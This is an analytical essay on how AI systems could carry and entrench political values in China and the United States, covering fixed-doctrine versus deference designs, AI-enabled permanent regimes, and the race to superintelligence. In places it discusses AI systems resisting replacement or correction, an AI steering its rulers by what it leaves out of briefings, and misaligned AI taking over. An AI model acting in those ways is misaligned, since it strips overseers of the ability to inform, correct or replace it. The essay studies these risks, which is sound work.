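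How far the effects of such training spread depends partly on the method. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on older Claude models with alignment training, which is meant to give a model the behaviour and values its developer wants. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test with very different, fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining the company's principles and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

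The Chinese standard requires companies to pass tests built from banks of questions, which encourages something close to the less successful method. If political training works the same way, models trained to pass these tests should handle the listed risks correctly and otherwise change little. Training a model on the reasons for the Party's positions might change it more deeply. This is an inference from experiments on misbehaviour, not politics. Even Anthropic's better methods have limits. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of the company's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

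Nearly all the political measurements also cover only single replies. A far more capable AI might spend months running a ministry or a police force, where it would have to choose between keeping order and allowing dissent in cases that no test questions cover. A model that recites the official line on Taiwan might make most of those choices much as an American model would, or it might extend that line in ways its developers never intended.

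## Must an AI hold a fixed doctrine, or follow whatever the ruling party says?

Developers who wanted a far more capable AI to uphold China's official values could give it a text to follow or an authority to obey. The text alone would give it very little guidance, because the twelve core socialist values are only words or short phrases such as "democracy", "harmony", "freedom" and "the rule of law". If a user asked whether China should hold competitive national elections, the AI could cite "democracy" to answer yes or "harmony" to answer no.

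Chinese official texts give some of these words a particular meaning. The Party's latest resolution on its own history, published in English by Xinhua as *Resolution of the CPC Central Committee on the Major Achievements* (2021), calls for "whole-process people's democracy", the Party's term for voting and consultation under its leadership. The resolution also praises the "people's democratic dictatorship" of the 1950s. NPC Observer's annotated translation, *2018 Amendment to the PRC Constitution* (2018), comments that the Chinese phrase for "rule of law" is closer to "rule by law" in practice.

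The meaning of "freedom" depends just as much on who defines it. China's constitution promises freedom of speech, assembly and demonstration. The 1978 version also guaranteed the rights to hold great debates and write big-character posters (handwritten political notices in public places). In 1980 the Party decided to abolish these rights and the legislature ratified the decision, according to Wikipedia's *Constitution of China*.

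### Why the Party interprets the values

In March 2018 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, amended the constitution by 2,958 votes to two. One amendment wrote the core socialist values into Article 24, which also requires the state to combat "capitalist, feudal, and other decadent ideas". Another added a statement to Article 1 that Party leadership is the defining feature of socialism with Chinese characteristics. Anyone who reads the "socialist" values as a reason to remove the Party from power therefore contradicts Article 1.

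Before the amendment, the constitution mentioned the Party only in its preamble, and Chinese scholars disagree about whether the preamble has legal force. NPC Observer points out that if it has none, the amendment made a competitive multi-party system unconstitutional for the first time.

Formally, the legislature's standing committee interprets the state constitution. But the twelve values came from the Party, which announced them in 2012 and put them into its own constitution in 2017, a year before the legislature added them to the state constitution. Several other phrases in the 2018 amendment also appeared in the Party's constitution first.

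The Party also decides what its doctrine has been. It has adopted three resolutions on its history, in 1945, 1981 and 2021, and in the latest it declared that the main conclusions of the earlier two remain valid. The 2021 resolution also describes how much the doctrine has changed. In 1956 the Party made economic development the country's main task. Mao Zedong then put class struggle first, and in 1978 the Party dropped class struggle and returned to economic development.

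These judgments also affect who governs. Suettinger (2017) argues in *Negotiating History* that Party leaders have used control of history to strengthen their own standing, and treats the 1981 resolution as one of the most important cases. According to the communiqué of the CPC Central Committee (1981), the only other item on the agenda of the meeting that approved the resolution was the election of Party leaders.

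### Two designs

Under *fixed doctrine*, an AI ranks outcomes by a text, T₀, set at one date. At any later time, the AI prefers outcome x to outcome y only if T₀, as the AI understands it, ranks x higher. No later instruction can change the ranking, though new facts may affect which action best serves the text.

Under *deference*, an AI ranks outcomes by what a named authority says at the time, so its ranking changes when the authority's position does. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution of this kind, whose values can be changed only by certain people's decisions.

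An AI that defers to an authority still needs a fixed rule for recognising that authority, such as "obey the latest decision of the Central Committee". An AI could also have a fixed text and a named authority that makes the final decision on what the text means. In practice that is deference too, because the authority can give a word like "democracy" any meaning without changing the text.

### The end of zero-Covid

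Suppose an AI had managed epidemic control in a Chinese city in late 2022. On 10 November, Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the Party's top committee that discussed 20 changes to the Covid rules, according to Xinhua's *Standing Committee of Political Bureau of CPC Central Committee discusses optimizing COVID-19* (2022). The measures, translated in Pekingnology's *China's 20 measures to optimize COVID controls*, told officials to "unswervingly" implement "dynamic zero-COVID" and said that the changes did not mean opening up. On 7 December, 27 days later, the State Council (China's cabinet) published ten more measures. These limited the strictest controls to particular apartments, floors or buildings and cancelled regular mass testing, according to the British Council.

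An AI whose fixed doctrine was the November text would have kept trying to eliminate every outbreak and treated the ten measures as a mistake. If its doctrine had contained only the general principle of putting people's lives first, it would have had to judge for itself whether reopening served that principle. It might have reopened the city months before the government did, or refused to reopen it at all.

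A deferential AI would have changed course in December only if it could tell that the authority had. Bishop (2022), in *More optimizing on the road to reopening*, noted that the ten measures neither mentioned dynamic zero-Covid nor declared it over. The State Council also ranks below the Party committee that had met in November. An AI that followed the most senior statement would have kept the old policy, while one that followed the newest would have dropped it. Human officials inferred from the silence that the policy had ended. An AI that needed a clear explanation would have had to wait until 12 December, five days after the measures, when a commentary said that Beijing had waited for vaccines and drugs, among other things, according to CCP Watch.

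### The reassessment of Mao

China has also tried something close to fixed doctrine. In February 1977, after Mao's death the previous September, a joint newspaper editorial called on the Party to defend whatever policy decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. Mao could give no more instructions, so these "two whatevers" amounted to a doctrine that could no longer change.

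Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, abandoned them within two years. Hua (1978), in *Speech at the Closing Session of the Central Committee Work Conference*, regretted having proposed them and admitted that they had limited people's thinking. Deng Xiaoping, who soon replaced Hua as the most powerful leader, had argued that following Mao's every word would "debase" Mao Zedong Thought, because its fundamental point was to seek truth from facts. The 1981 resolution held Mao chiefly responsible for the Cultural Revolution, the decade of purges and turmoil that began in 1966. But it kept Mao Zedong Thought as official doctrine by ruling that Mao's later errors were not part of it.

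An AI's response to these events would have depended on its design and, under fixed doctrine, on the date of its text:

| Source of the AI's values | Cultural Revolution, from 1966 | Economic reform, from 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Party doctrine as of 1956 | Opposes it, because the economy comes before class struggle | Supports the focus on growth, but may oppose a return to household farming |
| Mao's decisions as of 1976 | Text does not yet exist | Opposes much of it |
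| Whatever the Party's leading bodies say | Helps carry it out | Helps carry it out |

The Party's leading bodies approved the Cultural Revolution in 1966, so an AI that deferred to them would have taken part in the purges. The 1956 text would have protected against this. Fixed doctrine can therefore be safer when rulers go wrong, but only if the text was written when the doctrine was good, and its drafters can't know that at the time.

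### A permanent doctrine or a permanent office

If an AI could make its values last, giving it a fixed doctrine would make particular policies or principles permanent. An AI that deferred to the ruling party would instead make the party leadership's authority permanent, but leaders could still change policy, as they did in moving from class struggle to markets and from lockdowns to reopening. Under the second arrangement, a Chinese citizen who disliked a particular policy would have some hope of change, but someone who objected to one-party rule itself would have much less.

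Much depends on whether the office an AI obeys can give up its power. In February 1990, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee agreed to end the Party's constitutional monopoly on power. A ruling party that made a similar decision could tell its AI to obey elected governments instead, if the AI's rule for recognising authority let the current authority name a new one. Otherwise, the AI would treat that order as invalid and keep obeying the party, even though the party no longer wanted to rule alone.

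### What counts as "the Party"?

"Obey the Party" could mean obeying its leader, its official bodies or its stated ideals. Xinhua's text of the 2021 resolution requires members to uphold both Xi's "core position" and the authority of the Central Committee, without specifying what to do if the two conflict. The leader and the official bodies also endorse each other. In *Explanation of the Resolution of the CPC Central Committee*, Xi (2021) presented the resolution on behalf of the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, and the resolution confirmed his position.

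An AI that obeyed the Central Committee would give one person less power than an AI that obeyed the leader. Hua made a similar choice in 1978 when he asked officials to address their reports to the "Central Committee" instead of "Chairman Hua". But obeying the committee offers little protection when a leader dominates it, as Mao did in 1966.

An AI loyal to the Party's ideals would be more dangerous to Party leaders. The constitution of the Communist Party of China (2017) gives the realisation of communism as the Party's "highest ideal and ultimate goal". An AI that took this literally might conclude that a Party presiding over billionaires had betrayed its purpose. Mao reached a similar conclusion about his colleagues in 1966 and launched the Cultural Revolution against them. Such an AI would hold a fixed doctrine, because it would follow a text even against the Party's current leaders.

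### Succession, forgery and advice

Even a clear rule can fail during a struggle for power. In October 1976, a month after Mao's death, the leadership arrested the Gang of Four, who were all members of the Politburo, one of them a vice-chairman of the Party. An AI ordered to obey the Politburo would have had to decide whether to obey the four or treat them as the Politburo's enemies, and its decision might have determined who won.

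Fixed terms of office reduce this danger because everyone knows when power should pass. The National People's Congress' *Amendment to the Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) removed the limit of two consecutive terms for China's president. The change matters less here than it might seem, because the Party's top post is more powerful than the presidency and already had no such limit.

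Someone could also forge an order. Cloned faces and voices are already common enough that China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September on disputes about them (Cowhig, 2026, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*). An AI could protect itself by accepting only orders that several leaders had signed with secret digital keys. Suppose seven leaders hold keys and a valid order needs four signatures. If a thief has a 5 percent chance of stealing any one key, and the thefts are independent, the thief has about a 0.02 percent chance of getting at least four. But a coup could capture all seven leaders at once, and a valid signature doesn't show that the signer was free to refuse.

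The hardest problem is that the AI would also advise the people it obeys. Leaders depend on others to tell them what is happening. In 1978 a newspaper article arguing that practice is the only test of truth started a debate that helped end the two whatevers. Hua admitted that he did not read it when it came out and only heard about it from colleagues weeks later. If an AI had written all of Hua's briefings, it could have influenced his orders through what it left out.

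The authority's instructions would then partly reflect the AI's own choices. An AI could try to follow what its rulers *would* say if they were fully informed, but it would have to judge what that is, which gives it much of the power that deference was meant to leave with the rulers. Rulers could limit the problem by keeping human advisers and a second AI from another developer, though they would still have to decide which to believe when the advice differed.

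### Gaps, errors and unwilling rulers

A fixed text cannot cover everything. The 1981 resolution, for example, contains nothing about the internet or AI. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could handle new cases by starting a fresh copy of an AI with the original values, explaining the situation and asking for its judgment. Several copies could learn the facts in different ways and then discuss the answer. This would help stop the values from drifting, but it would not correct a mistake in them. A fresh copy of an AI built on Mao's 1976 positions would still put class struggle first.

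The 2021 resolution quotes Deng's warning that a party or nation dies when everything has to be done "by the book". An AI enforcing the two whatevers would have made Deng's own reforms impossible.

Rulers may also not want to be bound. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build a lasting institution with a goal they could not later change. Chinese leaders' behaviour fits this. The 2018 amendment added the ideologies of Hu Jintao and Xi to the four guiding ideologies already in the constitution's preamble, which would have been impossible if the text had been made permanent in 2017.

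This reluctance may weaken as a leader nears the end of a career. A leader about to hand over power loses much less freedom by fixing the doctrine than one with twenty years ahead, and could stop a successor from reversing their policies, as Deng reversed many of Mao's.

### Which design do China's rules imply?

China's rules do not directly address whether an AI must hold a fixed doctrine or follow whatever the ruling party says. They impose duties on companies and users, not on models, so any answer must be inferred from how the rules work.

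Most of the evidence suggests that an AI must follow the ruling party rather than a fixed doctrine. The values have no binding definitions, the standard's list of core-values risks ends with anything else that the law prohibits, and companies should update their keyword lists weekly. According to *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026), recent policy documents on AI follow Xi Jinping Thought. Xi is still in office and can add to this doctrine, so it isn't fixed. In *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026), the state security minister warns that AI-generated rumours threaten the country's "political, institutional and ideological security". This suggests that officials want to protect the Party's institutions as well as its ideas, though such a general phrase is weak evidence.

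The models themselves are closer to fixed doctrine. A company trains a model to pass tests based on the Party's positions at the time, and the model keeps what it learned until someone retrains it. If the Party reversed a policy tomorrow, a model downloaded last year would still give the old answer. China's system therefore follows the Party by replacing each fixed model with a newer one. This works for chatbots, which companies replace often, but it would work much less well for an AI that could resist replacement. A government that wanted to stay free to change policy would have to make such an AI defer to it.

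### The American version

The US purchasing rule leaves a similar choice open. Officials decide what counts as "ideological", because the presidential order names only DEI as an example of dogma and the government's standard contract clause does not define the word. An AI that treated the order's text as fixed doctrine would keep distrusting ideas such as unconscious bias even if later research supported them or a later president revoked the order. An AI that deferred to the president could reverse its position the day a new president took office.

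The requirement to be truth-seeking is different because it requires a model to follow the evidence rather than whoever holds office. A model that fully complied would sometimes have to contradict the government. The Chinese slogan that practice is the only test of truth could have the same effect. But in both countries somebody still has to decide what the evidence shows, and on disputed questions that person has much of the power that an interpreter of doctrine would have.

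"Obey the US government" is as ambiguous as "obey the Party". For example, federal courts in California and Washington disagreed about the administration's measures against Anthropic. An AI that obeyed the president would have treated all the measures as valid, while one that obeyed the courts would have had to work out which ruling covered which contract.

### Every rule needs an interpreter

A sceptic could say that the two countries differ less than this comparison suggests, because someone has to interpret any text. American judges decide what "freedom of speech" means, and presidents choose the judges, so an AI that followed the US Constitution would in practice follow whoever had final authority to interpret it. On this view, an AI that holds a fixed doctrine is only deferring to an unnamed interpreter, who may turn out to be the AI's developer.

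The sceptic is right that someone must interpret the text, but it matters how many interpreters there are and whether one can silence the others. When the California judge barred the government from enforcing its measures against Anthropic, the government could appeal but could not punish the judge. Voters can replace a president whose definition of ideology they dislike. Chinese courts also rule on AI, as the guidance on cloned faces and voices shows, but they cannot overrule the Party's reading of the core socialist values.

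The Party has had rival interpreters too. In February 1967 several members of the Politburo sharply criticised the Cultural Revolution at leadership meetings. Mao's side attacked them, calling their criticism an "adverse current". The Party eventually agreed with the critics, but the Cultural Revolution lasted nearly ten more years and ended only after Mao's death. The Party could recognise its error but had no way to make Mao listen.

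Courts and elections would restrain an AI only if it was built to respect them. If it obeyed the president alone, a court could declare an order unlawful and the AI would carry it out anyway. Its developers could instead build it to obey an order only if the order came from an elected government and no court had blocked it. The AI would then act more slowly and might not know what to do when courts disagreed. This procedure would also be permanent unless it allowed for its own replacement, even if people later thought of a better one.

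## How could an AI make political values permanent?

No government has yet made its political values permanent, because every government has depended on people, who die, disobey and change their minds. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AI systems could avoid these weaknesses and keep its values for millions of years.

### Why past regimes ended

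Regimes have failed often enough for political scientists to estimate yearly rates. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. In an average year, about 2 percent of monarchies and 13 percent of military regimes fell. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers democracies as well and starts in 1789. In the calm decades before the First World War, 1 to 5 percent of regimes broke down each year, compared with about 20 percent in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe.

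These rates depend on what counts as a new regime. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran under the Shahs as one regime from 1925 to 1979, while Djuve and colleagues split it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953.

Some regimes changed because their rulers died, but a ruler's death seems to threaten a regime's values more than its hold on power. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2005), calls succession the key to a totalitarian state's survival. He points out that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that China moved towards a market economy after Mao's. Both countries' ruling parties stayed in power through these large changes in policy. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz concluded in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that a death in office, unlike most changes of leader, rarely opens the way to a new regime. Of the 79 dictators who died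 in office between 1946 and 2012, 87 percent left a regime that survived the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016).

Others fell because their agents disobeyed. In Djuve and colleagues' data, regimes most commonly end in coups by soldiers or other insiders.

Beliefs also drifted. Caplan (Econlib, 2010) blames the Soviet collapse on a generation of half-hearted Communists who were not ruthless enough to keep power. That explanation is too simple on its own, but incumbents have often changed their own systems, for example by turning a monarchy into a republic or giving a colony self-rule. New technology can also change beliefs, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

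Finally, enemies won. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century.

### Storing the values

The first step of the argument is to preserve the values without loss. Writing preserves only part of what a person thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing a whole mind, which could be a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders.

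Computers can copy such a mind almost perfectly. A simple method of error correction keeps three copies and, wherever they differ, takes the majority version. If each copy is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.001, this is about 3 in a million. With five copies, it falls to about 1 in 100 million. Calculations need protection from errors, as stored data does, but the extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a million operations to a trillion roughly doubles it. Keeping copies in many places protects the data from fires and earthquakes.

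After this step, the ruler's death no longer causes change, because the founders' judgement outlives them. But the step depends on the copies making errors independently. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that every copy contains the same mistake, perhaps because the founders explained something badly, adding copies cannot reduce the failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

### Acting on the values

In the second step, AI systems take over the work of soldiers, police, engineers and officials. The regime then no longer needs any person's cooperation, so no one is in a position to stage a coup. No regime can be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that permanent loyalty will be much easier to secure from AI.

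These systems would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might change their values. The institution could limit this by regularly returning them to an earlier, tested state. For jobs that take years, a copy that has spent less time on the job could supervise. For example, an AI engineer might need such a copy to approve every new design. The institution could also test its systems in simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. If these methods work, they would prevent the systems' values from drifting.

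### Keeping others out

The third step assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It can then defeat any foreign army and stop its own population from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival AI.

Surveillance on that scale would once have been unaffordable. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, so a full-time AI watcher for one person would have cost about $88,000 a year. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the cost would be $88 a year. Prices have fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, and at those rates this would take between 12 and 39 years. Finnveden and colleagues think that much less surveillance would probably be enough.

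| Old cause of change | What removes it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die | A stored mind that does not age | Every copy shares an early mistake |
| Agents disobey | AI systems do their work | The systems are not loyal |
| Beliefs drift | Resets, tests and supervision | The old values give no clear answer to a new question |
| Enemies win | Dominance over all rivals | The institution never gains dominance, or loses it |

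### How low must the risk be?

A regime with a yearly risk of overthrow h survives n years with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, if the risk stays constant.

| Yearly risk | Survives a century | Survives 1,000 years | Even chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | about 1 in a million | effectively nil | 5 years |
| 2% (monarchies) | 13% | about 2 in a billion | 34 years |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 years |
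| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,900 years |
| 0.00007% (7 in ten million) | 99.99% | 99.9% | a million years |

A regime with a 1 percent yearly risk of ending would have to cut that risk by a factor of about 14,000 to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Removing most of the causes would not be enough. If the four old causes each contribute a quarter of the risk and AI removes three of them completely, the remaining risk of 0.25 percent a year gives the regime an even chance of lasting only 277 years.

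Natural disasters alone could eventually destroy the institution. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying human civilisation this century. If that rate continued, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving them for a million years. The institution would have to withstand disasters better than humanity can, which is plausible. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight and killing plants, and AI systems running on nuclear power would need neither sunlight nor plants.

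The risk may change over time. *The vulnerability of aging states* found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose over roughly its first two centuries, then levelled off. An AI institution could also become more fragile with age, but it might instead use each period of security to prepare for a longer one. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for the next 20, then the next 40.

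Suppose that such a government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in each period. After 17 periods, or 1.3 million years, it still has a 17 percent chance of being in power. If the risk instead starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the government has about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. Rulers would therefore need only enough security at the start to keep improving it, rather than all the technology for permanent rule.

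### The conditions

The argument depends on developers building AI that matches humans at every task, and they may need more time after that to make it stable. It also depends on the institution wanting to keep its power.

Above all, developers must be able to align AI with the chosen values, meaning that it competently pursues those values and never deliberately works against them. Finnveden and colleagues think it would be enough to solve a simple version of this problem, in which the AI has about human ability and its values are close to the founders'. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could forbid others to use less carefully built AI.

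The other main condition is that no rival can intervene, either because the institution is already dominant or because the leading powers created it together. Whether any country could gain that much power is a separate question. A country without global dominance could use the same methods at home, but its values would last only as long as it could stop other countries from intervening.

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and protection are solid, but they are less certain about those on alignment and drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by stopping all economic and technological progress.

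### Lasting a long time without being permanent

Values can also persist because they are expensive to replace, but this kind of lock-in ends when somebody pays to replace them. A government can change a railway gauge, for example, if it is willing to pay to alter every track and train. Similarly, many organisations cannot afford to retrain a leading AI model every time public values change, so *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes dividing the process into parts that they can reuse and update cheaply.

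AI could slow political change in other ways. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) found lock-in effects in simulated populations where everyone used an AI assistant. The simulation was very different from real politics, because it gave all the assistants the same settings and did not model people reacting against their advice. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents that enforced every law perfectly could obstruct legal reform. That seems right, since some reforms began with people who broke a law and showed others that little harm followed, though a legislature could still repeal a perfectly enforced law.

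We can call political values permanent if an AI would stop people from replacing them, even when most people wanted different values and were willing to pay for the change. Values that merely persist would give way after some delay and expense.

Values that persist can still become permanent later. MacAskill's example in the Forethought essay is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have survived in modified form for more than 250 years. If the United States built the first superintelligence and had AI enforce those values, the founders would have influenced the very long term even though they had no technology for doing so.

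### Would the stored values keep their meaning?

Storing a text does not store its meaning, as the twelve core socialist values show. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes this weakness in AI systems that take their values from written statements. A slogan such as "Family Values" may stand for a detailed position on child welfare or only show which political side someone is on. People with political influence can also try to get their slogans into the text.

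A stored mind could explain what the text was supposed to mean. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But Madison and Hamilton disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank, so their ghosts might disagree too. Founders who stored several minds would preserve such disagreements. They could avoid this by storing only one mind, but that would make one person's interpretation permanent.

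New circumstances are a harder problem. An AI devoted to the working class might one day govern a society in which machines did all the work. It would then be unclear whether the AI should serve the descendants of workers, everyone without property, or the machines. If new copies of the original mind gave different answers, the institution would know that the old values did not settle the question, but it would still have to choose an answer or avoid the subject. Its values could therefore stay the same on familiar questions while growing in ways the founders never chose.

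### Would the values drift anyway?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age physically.

The comparison with firms is weak, because a firm cannot reload its founders or test copies of its employees in a thousand staged crises. Software is a better comparison, because it often stops working when everything around it changes and the code stays the same. A stored mind would face a similar problem. An institution that feared drift enough could ban new technology and philosophical inquiry to keep the world changing as little as possible. This would probably work, but only while no rival kept inventing. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they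 can't rule out every source of drift.

Values could also be lost when an AI system is replaced with a better one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI will not help it trample on other countries, points out that AI systems already help develop their successors. A guarantee about one system does little good unless it also covers the systems that follow. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of passing on its values intact, the values would have a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 generations, or about 33 years at one new model every four months. An institution could avoid this risk by keeping its old AI, but then it would fall behind any rival that upgraded.

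### Would rulers choose permanence?

Rulers usually want to be able to change their minds, as China's leaders have done repeatedly. Many incumbents have also changed their own regimes, which suggests that people in power do not always want to preserve the system they inherited.

But rulers could come to hold power permanently without ever deciding to. MacAskill asks why someone who has secured power for a short time would not hold on a little longer, since power helps with almost any goal. Finnveden and colleagues add that advanced AI could bring so much technological and political upheaval that leaders of any ideology would need unusually stable institutions just to stay safe and in office for a normal lifetime. Once those institutions existed, making them last far longer might take little extra effort.

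A ruler can also keep the power to change policy while denying it to everyone else. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A dictator seems more likely to want this arrangement than a fixed doctrine, because it doesn't require him to give up any power.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that stable totalitarianism is not particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have extremely long-lasting effects. These views are compatible because he also counts much milder effects, such as the lasting influence that the leading country could have on how the world develops.

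### What if the AI has other values?

Developers might try to give an AI the Party's values, or America's, and fail. Anthropic's own researchers say that alignment training often generalises poorly, which is good reason to worry about present methods. An institution that was already dominant might have time to solve this problem, but a government would probably need powerful AI to become dominant, and it would have to align that AI while its rivals were still competing.

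Finnveden and colleagues think that if alignment failed, misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world. Some values might still become permanent, but no government would have chosen them.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI capable of real agency could delete any values people had imposed on it and would keep only those it identified with, such as autonomy and freedom from coercion. If this is right, a doctrine of obedience would be harder to make permanent than a liberal one. But an AI would judge any change to itself by the values it already had, so one that really valued the Party's rule would have no obvious reason to delete that value. The argument is more convincing for values that training has imposed only superficially, as may be the case with many of today's political refusals.

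Permanence would also make mistakes harder to correct. Researchers often consider the ability to change an AI's goals essential for preventing accidents, and *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges that locking in an AI's behaviour would probably mean deliberately suppressing that ability. If a ruler discovered a year after the lock-in that the AI had misunderstood "harmony", it would be too late to retrain the AI.

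## Could the first country to build superintelligence impose its values?

A government that wanted to make its values permanent worldwide would first need a decisive advantage over every other government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that whoever leads on superintelligence will have such an advantage.

### The argument for a decisive lead

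The argument starts with an AI that can do the work of an AI researcher. Its developer runs a very large number of copies, which improve AI much faster than people could and soon produce a superintelligence. The country that controls it has the equivalent of billions of brilliant scientists and engineers. It uses them to do decades of weapons research in a few years, after which rivals without such a system cannot resist.

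Aschenbrenner compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the US-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very rapidly.

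The argument depends on six assumptions:

- AI research accelerates itself. Each improvement helps AI find the next one sooner, and scarce chips or slow experiments don't hold it back for long.
- The lead lasts. No rival steals the system or catches up before the leader has turned it into military power.
- Better AI becomes better weapons. The leader can test new designs and build them in large numbers in the time it has.
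- The weapons defeat nuclear forces. The leader can destroy or block almost all of a rival's nuclear missiles.
- The government controls the AI. The company that built it cooperates, and the system obeys.
- The rival does not strike first. It leaves the leader's data centres alone while it could still damage them.

The Gulf War is not evidence for the nuclear assumption, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors. But if a rival had 300 warheads and the leading country stopped 99 percent of them, three would still get through, and few governments would risk losing three cities to spread their political values.

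The assumption about weapons is also open to doubt. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's but putting them into robots, drones and factories sooner. China could then have the stronger army despite its weaker AI. According to the essay, this strategy looks much worse if American models become superintelligent while Chinese ones are still approaching that level.

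### Drexel's three models

Drexel describes three ways competition between the United States and China could decide whose values AI carries. In the model closest to Aschenbrenner's, a country gains a dominant technical lead and its values spread with its power, as British law, language and institutions spread during the industrial revolution. In another, companies build values into products and export them. In the third, rivals gradually negotiate controls on the technology, and the country that shapes those controls gains influence.

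Drexel doubts the first model because it requires a breakthrough that the leader can defend, and even many optimistic researchers had become sceptical of a sudden takeoff by June 2026, when Drexel was writing. Chinese laboratories also follow American ones closely and at much lower cost. In 1945, many developers of the atomic bomb expected it to give the United States a lasting advantage, but the American monopoly ended four years later.

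The point about takeoff has weakened the most since it was made. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) wrote in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that recent updates suggest very powerful AI may arrive sooner than people had thought. Patel's forecast that AI will soon match the best human AI researchers also makes self-improvement look more likely.

The nuclear comparison is good evidence that a leader may not use its advantage. The United States had four years in which it could have threatened the Soviet Union without fear of nuclear retaliation, and it did not disarm the Soviet Union. The comparison is weaker evidence about how long a lead in AI would last. Atomic bombs could not help design better bombs, so American and Soviet physicists both worked at human speed. If AI made research ten times faster, a four-year lead would equal 40 years of progress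 at the ordinary pace.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, but every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

Estimates for individual models vary widely. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in five subjects. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported tests of hacking skills that Britain's AI Security Institute ran. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the analyst scaling01 (2026), placed Kimi K3 on two indexes that combine many tests, after Moonshot released the model in July.

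| Chinese model | Test | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 | Clark |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |

Kimi K3 came close to erasing the American lead on some coding tests, though Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported more broadly that it had "all but erased" that lead. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest American models at hacking, which matters more for a decisive lead than web design does.

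Gaps in test scores can also look misleadingly small. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a set of science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. But on a test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times DeepSeek's. This means that on tasks DeepSeek solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

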